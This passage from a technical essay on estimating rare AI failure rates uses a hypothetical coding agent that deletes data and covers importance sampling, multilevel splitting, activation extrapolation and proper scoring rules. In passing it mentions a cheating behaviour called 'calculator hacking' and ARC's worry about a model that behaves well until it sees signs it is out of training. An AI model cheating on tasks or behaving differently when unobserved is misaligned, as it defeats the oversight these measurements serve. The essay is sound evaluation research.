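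Changes in what users ask are harder to detect, but Williams and colleagues offer some reassurance about average rates. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from the time of GPT-5.2 and fixed their forecasts of how often it would misbehave before looking at data from real use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The worst forecast, for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low (1.7 cases per 100,000 against an observed 35.2), mainly because the test environment differed from the live one. The change in users' conversations alone would have put forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5.

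The tail of the risk distribution can shift much more than the average between testing and deployment. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum's squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when they took test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the others. They also prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extreme risks. Test and live tasks with similar permissions, tools and session lengths can therefore still have different tails, so the developer should also rerun a random sample of live tasks in a sandbox and compare the highest scores with those from the test.

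The forecast fails most abruptly when a new kind of misuse appears, which can happen because attackers adapt to the model and users find new applications for it. Jones and colleagues leave this problem to later work, but they suggest tracking the highest per-query failure probability during deployment. The coding agent handles 100,000 tasks in about two days, so its developer could check the forecast quickly. In the example with β at 0.2, it would not be surprising if the worst task had a failure probability somewhat above 2.6%. But if the line were right, only one task in two million would reach 13%, so the chance of finding any task above that level among the 100,000 would be just 5%. Such a task would be good evidence that the forecast is too low. If several such tasks resemble one another and nothing in the test set, the likely cause is a new kind of use, and the developer should add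 those tasks to the test before fitting another line.

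## Sampling rare failures more often than they occur

Extrapolating from the riskiest queries requires an assumption about failures that nobody has seen. A developer can instead make failures common enough to count, then correct the count. In the earlier example, one task in 1,000 runs with full access to the machine and one in 1,000 of those ends in a deletion, so a representative test of 30,000 tasks will almost certainly show none. If the developer takes half of the test tasks from those that customers run with full access, it can expect 15 deletions. Such tasks are then 500 times as common as in real use, so each deletion counts as 1/500 of a deletion:

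(15/500) ÷ 30,000 = 10^-6.

This is importance sampling: sampling from a distribution in which failures are more common, then reweighting the results to recover the true rate. But only 15,000 of the test tasks are now ordinary, so if none of them fails, the upper bound on their failure probability doubles from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000. The estimate of one in a million is right only if the failure probability on ordinary tasks is far below this bound.

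### Reweighting the outputs

The same correction works for output chance. For a given query, let p(y) be the probability that the model gives the output y, and let F(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The per-query failure probability is the sum of p(y)F(y) over all possible outputs. If another model gives the same output with probability q(y), then

Σ p(y) F(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × F(y).

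The right-hand side is an average over the second model's outputs. A tester can therefore draw N outputs from the second model and calculate

(1/N) Σ w(y_i) F(y_i), where w(y) = p(y)/q(y).

The weight w corrects for how much more often the second model produces each output. If the second model writes a certain failing answer once in 1,000 runs and the original writes it once in two million, that answer has a weight of 1/2,000. The average of this estimate over many repetitions equals the true probability if the second model can produce every failure that the original can.

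Suppose the second model fails in 20% of 500 draws, and its failures have an average weight of 5 × 10^-4. The estimate is 0.2 × 5 × 10^-4, or 10^-4. If that is correct, 500 direct draws from the original model would produce no failures 95% of the time. Most of the other times they would produce one failure, and the estimate would be 1 in 500, which is 20 times too high.

How good the estimate is depends on two things, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate in a formula. If r is the share of draws that fail and c is the standard deviation of the failures' weights divided by their average, the squared relative error of the estimate is

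(1/N) × [(1−r)/r + c²/r].

The first term shrinks as failures become more common, and the second is zero if all failures have the same weight. With 500 draws, r = 20% and equal weights, the standard error is 9% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million draws to match that precision. If the weights' standard deviation is three times their average, the standard error rises to 31% of the estimate. A second model that fails very often therefore helps little if it fails in ways that the original rarely does.

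### Harmful answers from five models

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models from their repeated-sampling experiment. For each model, the second model was an altered copy more prone to fail. They drew 1,000 answers per request from the copy and compared the resulting estimates with those from 10,000 answers drawn directly from the original. The estimates generally agreed. Importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities around 10^-4.

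They also tested two of the models on harmless but leading questions, 20 that invite flattery and 20 that invite made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

The agreement has been checked only down to about 10^-4, because 10,000 direct answers cannot measure anything rarer. The comparison also leaves out every request for which those answers contained no failure, about 73% of requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. These are the requests with the rarest failures. Some published estimates are far below 10^-4. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5.0 × 10^-12, which would take trillions of direct answers to confirm. That estimate could be right, or it could be too low because the altered copy failed in ways that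 Phi-4 almost never does and missed a more likely kind of failure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request is exactly zero, which means only that no sampled answer counted as harmful.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) later obtained weaker results with the method when they compared it with their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. One test measured how often a small story-writing model would continue a particular opening with a toxic story. About a million direct samples put the probability at 1.24 × 10^-5. With 14,336 samples per run, the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues gave an average estimate of 1.67 × 10^-5, but estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10^-5. With the same number of samples, direct sampling would have had a standard deviation of only 2.9 × 10^-5. Importance sampling still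 had a practical advantage because it returned zero in only about 11% of runs, while direct sampling would have returned zero in about 84%.

In a test on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the method's estimates were 31% and 44% too low for two requests and more than twice too high for a third. But for the first two, the altered copy failed no more often than the original model, which suggests that it was poorly tuned for them. The test was run by proponents of a rival method, who rarely use the best version of the method they are comparing against. Still, the coding agent's developer would also have to tune the altered copy, and wouldn't have a million direct samples to check the estimate against.

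The method also requires the probability of each output under both models, so the tester needs access to the model's weights. The agent's developer has that access if it built the underlying model, but a customer or outside auditor who can only send queries does not.

### One-token events in small models

This line of work on language models began with a much simpler problem, estimating how often a random input would lead a model to produce a particular next token. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. They gave these models random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code or unconnected English words. The models always chose the most probable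 next token.

Wu and Hilton called this low probability estimation. Its great advantage is that researchers can measure the true probabilities by using a very large sample. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They then gave each estimation method a budget of 2^16 (65,536) model calls, which is too few for direct sampling to be much use.

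Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that search for inputs leading to the target token. Position-by-position search makes tokens that favor the target more common at each position in the input, treating the positions as independent. Random-walk search changes one token at a time and keeps returning to promising inputs, so it can find tokens that favor the target only in combination.

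Their other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of failure without finding any failing inputs. A model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, before it picks a token. Wu and Hilton collected activations from ordinary inputs and estimated how often such activations would fall in the region that produces the target token. Their better version splits each list of activations into two parts and assumes the parts vary independently. Combining every first part with every second part then turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the margin by which the target token loses to the leading one.

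Both search methods beat the better extrapolation method, which beat the normal distribution. The normal distribution was barely better than giving the same answer every time. Position-by-position search did better on the smaller models and random-walk search on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

That ranking depends on Wu and Hilton first adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which they did because the methods often returned zero. A developer could not fit this formula for a real failure, because the true probabilities would be unknown.

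Extrapolation may still be necessary for some failures. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) summary of Wu and Hilton's work there, gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces one particular hash is practically impossible, so any search will estimate the probability as zero. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Similarly, if a coding agent deleted data only after reading a secret password, a search would probably never find the password. ARC also worries about a related case, a model that behaves well until it sees signs that it is no longer in training.

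### Multilevel splitting

A tester can also use multilevel splitting, which breaks the path to a rare failure into stages and estimates its tiny probability as a product of larger conditional ones. If a run must pass six levels to fail, and has a one-in-ten chance of passing each level it reaches, the failure probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The tester starts 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 or so that pass the first level, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and lets the copies continue separately. Six rounds take 6,000 partial runs. If the runs at each level were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of 23% of its value. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million complete runs to match that.

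For the coding agent, the developer could save the state of every test task when the agent first holds credentials that can delete production data. The developer could then continue each saved task many times, save the states in which the agent drafts a destructive command, and continue those in turn. This method uses the same four steps as the earlier breakdown but replaces the engineers' judgements with measured frequencies. However, continuations of the same task share its history, so 10,000 continuations that all descend from three tasks provide little evidence about the thousands of other situations in which a deletion could begin.

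The levels also have to measure progress towards the failure, which is difficult when the system being tested is an agent. Yang and colleagues observe that whether an agent deleted important data is well defined, but that there is no natural score for how close it came. Suppose the agent's decisive mistake is an early belief that the database is a disposable copy. If the score is based only on the agent's commands, the tester will discard most of the dangerous runs before they look dangerous.

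Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the small models and random inputs of Wu and Hilton, but they worked with activations instead of text. Their score is the margin between the target token and its strongest competitor. The method starts with 2,000 sets of activations, discards the 60% with the lowest scores, and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then moves all 2,000 in small random steps that never take their scores below the cutoff for that round. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes about 15 rounds.

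They also compared all the methods on their raw estimates, without the adjustment to known answers. The table gives average losses, where lower is better. The loss functions differ in how heavily they penalize underestimates, so numbers are comparable only within the same half of the table.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Over- and underestimates penalized about equally** | | | |
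| Position-by-position search | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Random-walk search | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Activation extrapolation | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Splitting in activation space | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| **Underestimates penalized much more** | | | |
| Position-by-position search | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Random-walk search | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Activation extrapolation | 8 | 2,000 | 860 |
| Splitting in activation space | 670 | 20,500 | 4,500 |

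The search methods, which came first in the original ranking, are last here because so many of their estimates were zero. Splitting was closest to the truth on average, and extrapolation mostly guessed too high. A developer who fears underestimates more than false alarms would therefore do better with extrapolation, which is also 300 to 400 times faster. (Parulekar and Liu fixed an error in its published code, which improved its results.)

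Splitting's lead in the upper half of the table is somewhat uncertain. At a probability of 10^-9, even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, so the estimate used as the true value has a standard error of nearly 50%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest hits, splitting no longer beat extrapolation consistently. Both methods can also count activations that no real input would produce.

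Liu and colleagues' method applies splitting to text from the unaltered model. It keeps a fixed number of half-written answers and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure, judged by a safety score or the model's activations. It then copies answers in the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones. Each answer has a weight, and the copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged, so the estimate is right on average however badly the tester chooses the groups. But bad groups make the method nearly useless in practice. With random groups, about 91% of runs on the toxic-story task returned zero. With the best groups, the method was as precise as direct sampling with about twice as many samples, a modest gain for a failure with a probability of one in 80,000.

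The splitting method's more important advantage is that its samples can be reused when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues sampled for one definition of a toxic story, then reused the samples for a broader one with a true probability of 2.9 × 10^-4. Most versions of the splitting method gave estimates within about 2% of the true value. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because the altered copy had concentrated on the original kind of failure. The coding agent's developer will need new samples from an altered copy if it first counts only deletions that break an explicit prohibition and later adds those the user plainly never intended.

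### Failures that the sampler misses

The main danger of these methods is that they can produce an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. Suppose that, on a certain task, the coding agent can delete data in two ways. It issues a wrong command with probability one in a million, and writes a faulty clean-up script with probability nine in a million. The developer's altered copy issues the wrong command in 20% of runs but writes the faulty script in only one run in a million.

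In 500 draws, the developer will see about 100 wrong commands and almost certainly no faulty script. If the weights are similar, the estimate will be about one in a million with a standard error of around 9%, but the true probability is ten times higher. If every task carried this risk, the developer would expect 20 deletions a year and get 200.

The estimate is still correct on average, but that guarantees little about any single experiment. About 1,999 experiments in 2,000 will contain no faulty script, and they will all give similar, wrong estimates. In the remaining one, the faulty script's weight of nine will raise the estimate to 1.8%, or 360,000 deletions a year, which the developer would probably take for a bug.

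Similarly, when Parulekar and Liu ran their splitting method five times on the same target, the estimates typically differed by a factor of 1.3 or less, but the errors varied between targets by factors from about 5 to more than 1,000. On random hexadecimal inputs, one of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low. When they assumed that activations follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme values rarer, 11 of the 12 were that low. Repeating a run with the same sampler therefore measures the sampler's noise but may not reveal its bias at all.

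A standard check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted failures that would be as informative as those observed:

(Σw)² / Σw², summed over the failures.

If one of 100 failures has half of the total weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, the effective sample size is only about four. A low value is a clear warning, but a high value is only weak reassurance because the formula leaves out any failure that never appears in the sample. In the example with the faulty script, the effective sample size would be close to 100. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a tester using their method cannot confirm from the observed weights that the sampler covers the paths it hasn't found.

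Another check is to average the weights of all outputs, including the safe ones. The average should be 1. If it is 0.6 in a large sample, the altered copy is probably missing a large part of what the original does. But if failures have a probability of one in a million, missing all of them would lower the average only from 1 to 0.999999, so this check can't detect missing failures, the problem that matters most.

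The developer needs evidence from outside the sampler. It can build several altered copies in different ways and compare their estimates and the kinds of deletion they produce. If only one copy deletes files by writing faulty scripts, the other copies' estimates are too low. The developer can also check whether any copy fails in the same way as past incidents, including those at other companies. Finally, it can use importance sampling to estimate the rate of a milder failure, such as edits outside the requested folder, and compare the result with direct sampling. If importance sampling gives one in 50,000 for a failure that happens once in 5,000 tasks, its estimate for deletions deserves little trust.

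Mixing in some runs of the original agent limits the damage from a bad copy. If a tenth of all draws come from the unaltered agent, the mixture produces every output at least a tenth as often as the original does, so no weight can exceed ten and the estimate can't depend on one very large weight. Mixing won't help the developer find the faulty script, though, because the script would still appear in only about two of every million draws.

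### From one token to a long task

The rarest failures with known probabilities come from the least realistic tests. For each study, the table shows the rarest event whose estimated probability could be checked against a separate measurement.

| Study | Model | Event | Rarest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | 1 to 4 layers | A particular next token after a random input | 10^-9 |
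| Yang and colleagues | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | Artificial text events, such as the presence of a chosen token | 10^-9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 33 million parameters | A toxic story | about 10^-5 |
| Angell and colleagues | Five safety-trained models, most with 1 to 8 billion parameters | A harmful answer to one request | about 10^-4 |

Yang and colleagues report the most encouraging results for very rare outputs. They also sample from an altered copy of the model. For the token events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the work of preparing the copy. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events below 10^-7 were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is impressive for events that direct sampling would almost never produce,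 but for the coding agent, the same margin of error around an estimate of 20 deletions a year would run from about one to 320.

Long outputs make importance sampling harder because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios between the two models for every token. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the models typically differ by about 10% per token. At 100 tokens per output, a weighted sample provides about as much information as an unweighted sample 37% of its size. At 1,000 tokens, about 22,000 weighted outputs provide as much information as one unweighted output. An agent's task can be many times longer, and the weight has to include the tokens in its reasoning as well as its commands. Tokens written by the unaltered agent have a ratio of exactly 1, so the developer can limit the problem by using the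 altered copy for only a short part of each task, provided they know which part determines whether a deletion happens.

The responses of the agent's environment cancel out of the weight, because a database or file system responds to a command in the same way whichever copy of the agent issued it. Angell and colleagues give the corresponding formula for conversations with several turns, but they tested only single answers from models that don't reason first. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* instead explores complete outputs through a chain of small changes. Yang and colleagues report that this approach found no failures for events with verified probabilities below about 10^-5.

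Even a perfect estimate for one task does not give the agent's failure rate on other tasks. To estimate the overall rate from the agent's outputs, the developer would have to repeat the procedure on many tasks and average the results, or use them to forecast behavior on unseen queries. With 500 draws on each of 1,000 tasks, that takes 500,000 runs. If the developer instead ran the agent directly on 500,000 different, representative tasks and saw no deletion, the upper bound on the rate would be one in 167,000, without any assumption about an altered copy. Direct runs are the safer way to estimate the rate across all tasks. Importance sampling is more useful for the few tasks that already look dangerous, where the developer wants to know whether the agent would delete the data once in 1,000 runs or once in a million.

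## Checking and scoring estimates of rare events

Suppose one engineer estimates the coding agent's deletion probability at one in a million per task and another estimates it at one in 100,000. If 30,000 test tasks produce no deletions, that result favors the first estimate by only 1.3 to 1, which is too little to suggest that either engineer is wrong.

### Separating one in a million from one in 100,000

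Telling these two estimates apart takes about 630,000 tasks. If the true rate is one in a million, that many tasks have only a 3% chance of producing three or more deletions. If the true rate is one in 100,000, they have a 5% chance of producing two or fewer. The developer can side with the second engineer after three or more deletions and with the first otherwise. The agent completes 630,000 tasks in less than 12 days of normal use. Separating one in 100 million from one in ten million takes a hundred times as many tasks, or more than three years of use.

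A developer can check estimates of rare failures sooner by pooling many different kinds. Suppose the developer estimates that 21 unrelated failures each have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on a task. The 30,000 test tasks then provide 630,000 chances for a failure. The expected total is 0.63 failures if the estimates are right and 6.3 if they are all ten times too low. When the estimates differ, the total they predict is their sum multiplied by the number of tasks.

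A pooled count measures the engineer's overall accuracy more than the accuracy of any single estimate. A bad estimate for deletions can go unnoticed among twenty good ones. The calculation also assumes that the failures don't share a cause.

### Brier and logarithmic penalties

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Let r be the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier penalty is (r−x)², which some authors double. The logarithmic penalty is −ln r if the failure happens and −ln(1−r) if it doesn't.

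If the true probability is p, a wrong forecast adds (r−p)² to the expected Brier penalty. Confusing one in 1,000 with one in a million therefore costs about 10^-6 in either direction, which is almost nothing for a thousandfold error. The extra logarithmic penalty is

p ln(p/r) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−r)).

Under the logarithmic score, stating one in 1,000 when the truth is one in a million adds about 0.001 to the expected penalty, and the opposite mistake adds about 0.006. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

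The Brier score can also rank estimates in a way that few developers would accept. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the agent makes 20 deletions a year, an estimate of zero gets a better expected score than an estimate of 42 a year. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that the score encourages forecasts of zero too much. This objection is fair when a developer has to choose between two imperfect estimates, but it is too strong for a forecaster who knows the true probability, because stating that probability still gives the best expected score.

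*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence and rewards erring on the side of caution. That holds when two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, but not when they miss by the same factor. If the true rate of deletions is one in a million, stating one in 1,000 adds an average penalty of 0.001 per task, while stating one in a billion adds only 0.000006. The score penalizes the high estimate slightly on every task without a deletion, but it penalizes the low estimate only when a deletion happens, about once in a million tasks.

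Even a proper score gives the right ranking only on average. After the 30,000 clean tasks, the engineer who said one in a million leads the other by 0.27 points on the logarithmic score, but a single deletion would shift the difference by 2.3 points in the other engineer's favor. Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two scores and expressing no preference if the interval includes zero. They also prove that the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists had used to rank earthquake forecasts, is generally improper, with a bias that depends on which other forecasts are being compared.

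### Forecasts of zero

If a forecaster gives a failure zero probability and it happens, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite. A forecaster can recover from the Brier penalty but not from the logarithmic one. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) compares the infinite penalty to the bankruptcy of a gambler who has staked everything on the wrong outcome, and suggests not allowing forecasts of zero.

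Capping the penalty makes the score improper, although it seems simpler. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to forecast events, proves this for a score that treats any probability below one in 1,000 as one in 1,000. Under that score, the penalty for a failure is never more than 6.9, so a forecaster who answers zero risks no larger a penalty than one who answers one in 1,000, and receives no penalty if the failure doesn't happen. Anyone who believes the probability is below about 0.27% therefore gets the best expected score by answering zero. The developer should instead set a lowest permitted answer, such as one in a trillion.

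MacKay warns that a bonus has to be proportional to the score, because forecasters competing for a single prize have a reason to exaggerate. For example, if a failure has a 2% chance of happening each quarter, an engineer who always reports a probability of zero will have the best score in 98% of quarters.

### Scoring estimates against a known rate

Researchers who have measured a rare event's probability with a huge sample can compare an estimate with it directly. Wu and Hilton did so with the Itakura–Saito loss,

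p/r − ln(p/r) − 1.

The score depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so a tenfold error counts the same at 10^-9 as at 10^-5. The score is undefined when the estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton fitted their estimates to the known probabilities before scoring them, replacing each estimate r with ar^c + b.

Parulekar and Liu designed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss to avoid that adjustment. They start from a general result that every smooth proper rule for a yes-or-no event corresponds to a weight function ω. The extra expected penalty for stating r when the truth is p is

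∫ (t−p) ω(t) dt, taken from t = p to t = r.

In other words, the penalty builds up along the way from the truth to the estimate, and each small step costs its distance from the truth times the weight at that point. The Brier score has a constant weight, the logarithmic score has a weight of about 1/t for small probabilities, and the Itakura–Saito loss has a weight of 1/t². Parulekar and Liu use

ω(t) = (t+ε)^(−α).

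A larger α puts more weight near zero, which penalizes underestimates more heavily. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor receive about the same penalty, and at α = 2 the loss is practically the Itakura–Saito loss. The small shift ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero.

To average over many events, they multiply each penalty by p^(α−2−γ). With γ = 0, events of different rarity count about equally. With γ = 1, an event that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much.

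The table gives the cost of three thousandfold errors, ignoring the shift. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | True 1 in 1,000, stated 1 in a million | True 1 in a million, stated 1 in 1,000 | True 1 in a million, stated 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 10^-12 |
| Logarithmic | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.000006 |
| Itakura–Saito | 992 | 5.9 | 992 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

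With the shifts ε from Parulekar and Liu's experiments, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event incurs a loss of about 1,100 at α = 1.5 and about three million at α = 2. The size of this loss depends on the choice of ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the losses of methods that often return zero fell steeply as ε grew, but the comparison between the two leading methods, splitting and extrapolation in activation space, hardly changed.

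That comparison does depend on α. At α = 1.5, splitting had a lower loss than extrapolation in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and type of input. At α = 2, it had a higher loss in all 24. Older measures show the same reversal on average, so the new loss did not cause it. At α = 2, the loss penalizes extrapolation's overestimates less than it would penalize underestimates, and extrapolation's errors also vary less from one target to another. In the two-layer model, one type of input, random hexadecimal characters, accounts for 93% of splitting's total loss at α = 2.

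### The dispute over caution

If we underestimate the deletion rate, customers could lose their data, while overestimating it might only delay a release. For similar reasons, some scholars want scores for forecasts of existential risk to penalize underestimates much more than overestimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock disagree in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They want forecasters to give unbiased estimates and policymakers to add caution when making decisions. If policymakers ignore every risk below 1%, they would rather educate them than inflate the forecasts, which would damage the forecasters' credibility.

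Inflated estimates cause another problem in the coding agent example. Suppose an engineer believes the probability of a deletion is one in a million but reports one in 100,000 to be safe, and a manager who doesn't know this adds another factor of ten. The release decision is then based on an estimate of 2,000 deletions a year instead of 20, and nobody can tell how much of that estimate is caution.

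However, a scoring rule can penalize underestimates more heavily without encouraging forecasters to inflate their estimates. Not all proper rules treat both kinds of error symmetrically, although Karger and colleagues describe them that way. In the integral above, the penalty changes at a rate of (r−p)ω(r) as the stated probability r rises. This rate is negative when r is below p and positive when it is above, so the penalty is lowest at r = p for any positive weight function. At α = 3, a tenfold underestimate receives 100 times the penalty of a tenfold overestimate, yet forecasters still do best by stating the probability they believe. The unequal weights matter when every available estimate is wrong, because they determine which error is worse.

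A scoring rule in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) penalizes the two kinds of error unequally, based on whether a forecast is above the event's usual rate. If that rate is one in 100,000, a forecast above it receives a penalty of 0.00001 when the event doesn't occur, and a forecast at or below it receives a penalty of 0.99999 when the event does. The rule is proper, but it gives forecasts of one in a million and one in a trillion the same score because both are below the usual rate.

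The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. The coding agent's developer can use a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily to choose between estimation methods, ask for honest estimates, and add a safety margin when deciding whether to release the agent. For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 and a γ of 1 or 2. The drawback of a high γ is that it gives the most weight to the rarest events, whose measured rates are the least certain.

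Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who studies extreme risks, raises a more basic objection, rejecting single-value forecasts of fat-tailed quantities, in which a few enormous cases can outweigh all the others (Taleb, 2020). Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Probability Conflation* that a decision-maker can learn little about the expected loss from even a good estimate of the probability that the loss exceeds some threshold.

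Suppose the developer counts only deletions of more than 1,000 records, and the probability of losing more than x records is proportional to x^(−a). The expected loss from these deletions is the threshold times the probability of exceeding it, multiplied by a/(a−1). That factor is 2 when a is 2 and 11 when a is 1.1. When a is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues estimate that a is well below 1 for wars and pandemics. Errors in the probability can also produce larger errors in the corresponding loss size. When a is 0.5, a tenfold error in the probability becomes a hundredfold error in the loss size.

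Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied to an earlier version of this criticism in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They argue that nobody can afford to prepare for every conceivable disaster, so anyone who sets priorities is judging probabilities, at least implicitly. They want forecasters to estimate the probabilities and policymakers to decide when to raise an alarm. They also accept proper scoring rules tailored to what decision-makers value. But they concede that their tournaments used questions about events to which experts had assigned probabilities between 10% and 90%, and that nobody had tested whether their methods work for extreme risks.

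Taleb's objection barely applies to the agent's deletion rate, because the developer can count deletions and eventually check the rate. It does apply to the damage, since one deletion might destroy a test table and another a hospital's records. Both sides' doubts apply to a single catastrophe, because the size of the harm may matter more than its probability, and there is no track record of forecasting skill at such low probabilities.

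### Validation on known events

The developer can't check the deletion estimate before release, but it can check whether the same people and methods estimate other rare failures well. It can follow the example of Wu and Hilton, who measured the true probabilities with far more samples than the estimation methods could use. The developer can measure the rates of milder failures in a year of logs from the previous version, about 20 million tasks, and give the estimators only 30,000 of those tasks. A one-in-a-million failure will appear about 20 times in the full logs, which gives its measured rate a standard error of 22%. Rarer failures have too few cases to serve as a reference.

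The developer should mix these failures with the deletion question and not reveal which answers it knows. Otherwise, people may take more care with the questions they know someone will check. The developer should also settle every method before the final test. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four kinds of input and tested them on four others. Parulekar and Liu tuned their method on events with probabilities from 10^-5 to 10^-3, which direct sampling can measure, before trying it on rarer ones.

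Methods that extrapolate need to be tested on a larger sample that wasn't used to make the forecasts. The developer can make forecasts from 300 tasks and check them against 3,000, then against 30,000, and finally against the full logs. If the typical error grows from threefold to tenfold between the first two checks, a forecast for 20 million tasks will probably have an even larger error.

The developer should record each miss as the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the measured rate. A miss of +1 is then an estimate ten times too high, and −1 is one ten times too low. The results might look like this:

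| Hidden failure (hypothetical) | Measured rate | Estimate | Miss in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit outside the requested folder | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | +0.4 |
| Command run on the wrong server | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 | −0.4 |
| Overwriting of unsaved work | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 6 million | −1.5 |
| Removal of another user's access | 1 in 900,000 | 0 | zero, counted separately |

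Here the estimates become too low as the failures become rarer, so any estimate for deletions may also be too low. An average could hide this pattern. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in a large set of expert forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, in which case their average may never converge as more forecasts are added. The median error and the number of errors in each power-of-ten range are more stable.

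Errors measured in powers of ten are a poor basis for rewards, however, because squared logarithmic error is not a proper score. Suppose an engineer considers rates of 10^-4 and 10^-8 equally likely. The probability of a deletion on the next task is the average, 5 × 10^-5, or 1,000 deletions a year. But the engineer would minimize the expected squared logarithmic error by reporting 10^-6, or 20 deletions a year.

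Four hidden failures are too few to establish much. If ten estimates are all within a factor of ten of the measured rates, the 95% upper bound on the share of estimates that miss by more is still 26%. It takes 29 such estimates to bring the bound below 10%. The bound applies to deletions only if they are about as hard to estimate as the hidden failures.

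## Combining the estimates and reporting the result

Suppose that, before the test, the coding agent's developer considered four deletion rates per task equally likely: 10^-3, 10^-4, 10^-5 and 10^-6. After the 30,000 clean tasks, the developer updates these probabilities using Bayes' theorem. The developer multiplies each probability by (1−p)^30,000, the chance that an agent with deletion rate p would pass the whole test, and rescales the four results to add up to 100%.

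| Deletion rate | Weight before the test | Chance of a clean test | Weight after the test | Deletions a year at this rate | Share of the expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 25% | about 10^-13 | practically 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 10^-4 | 25% | 5% | 3% | 2,000 | 57 |
| 10^-5 | 25% | 74% | 42% | 200 | 84 |
| 10^-6 | 25% | 97% | 55% | 20 | 11 |

The weighted average rate falls from 2.8 × 10^-4 to 7.6 × 10^-6, which lowers the expected number of deletions from about 5,600 a year to about 150. Most of the drop comes from eliminating the highest rate. More than a third of the remaining 150 expected deletions come from a rate that now has a weight of only 3%.

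The two lowest rates would both usually produce a clean result, so the test hardly separates them. Their weights depend mainly on what the developer believed before the test. An optimist who started with 97% on 10^-6 and 1% on each of the others would now expect 22 deletions a year. A pessimist who started with 20%, 50%, 20% and 10% on the four rates, from highest to lowest, would expect 300.

The choice of candidate rates also matters, because a rate missing from the list can never gain weight. If the developer adds 10^-7 and 10^-8 and gives all six rates equal weight, the expected number of deletions after the test falls from 150 to 72. The chance of a year without a deletion changes far more, rising from practically zero to 25%.

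Even a flat prior, which treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, is hardly neutral. Someone who holds it is 99.99% sure before the test that the agent fails more than once in 10,000 tasks. After n clean tasks, the prior gives an average failure rate of 1/(n+2), or about 670 deletions a year for the coding agent.

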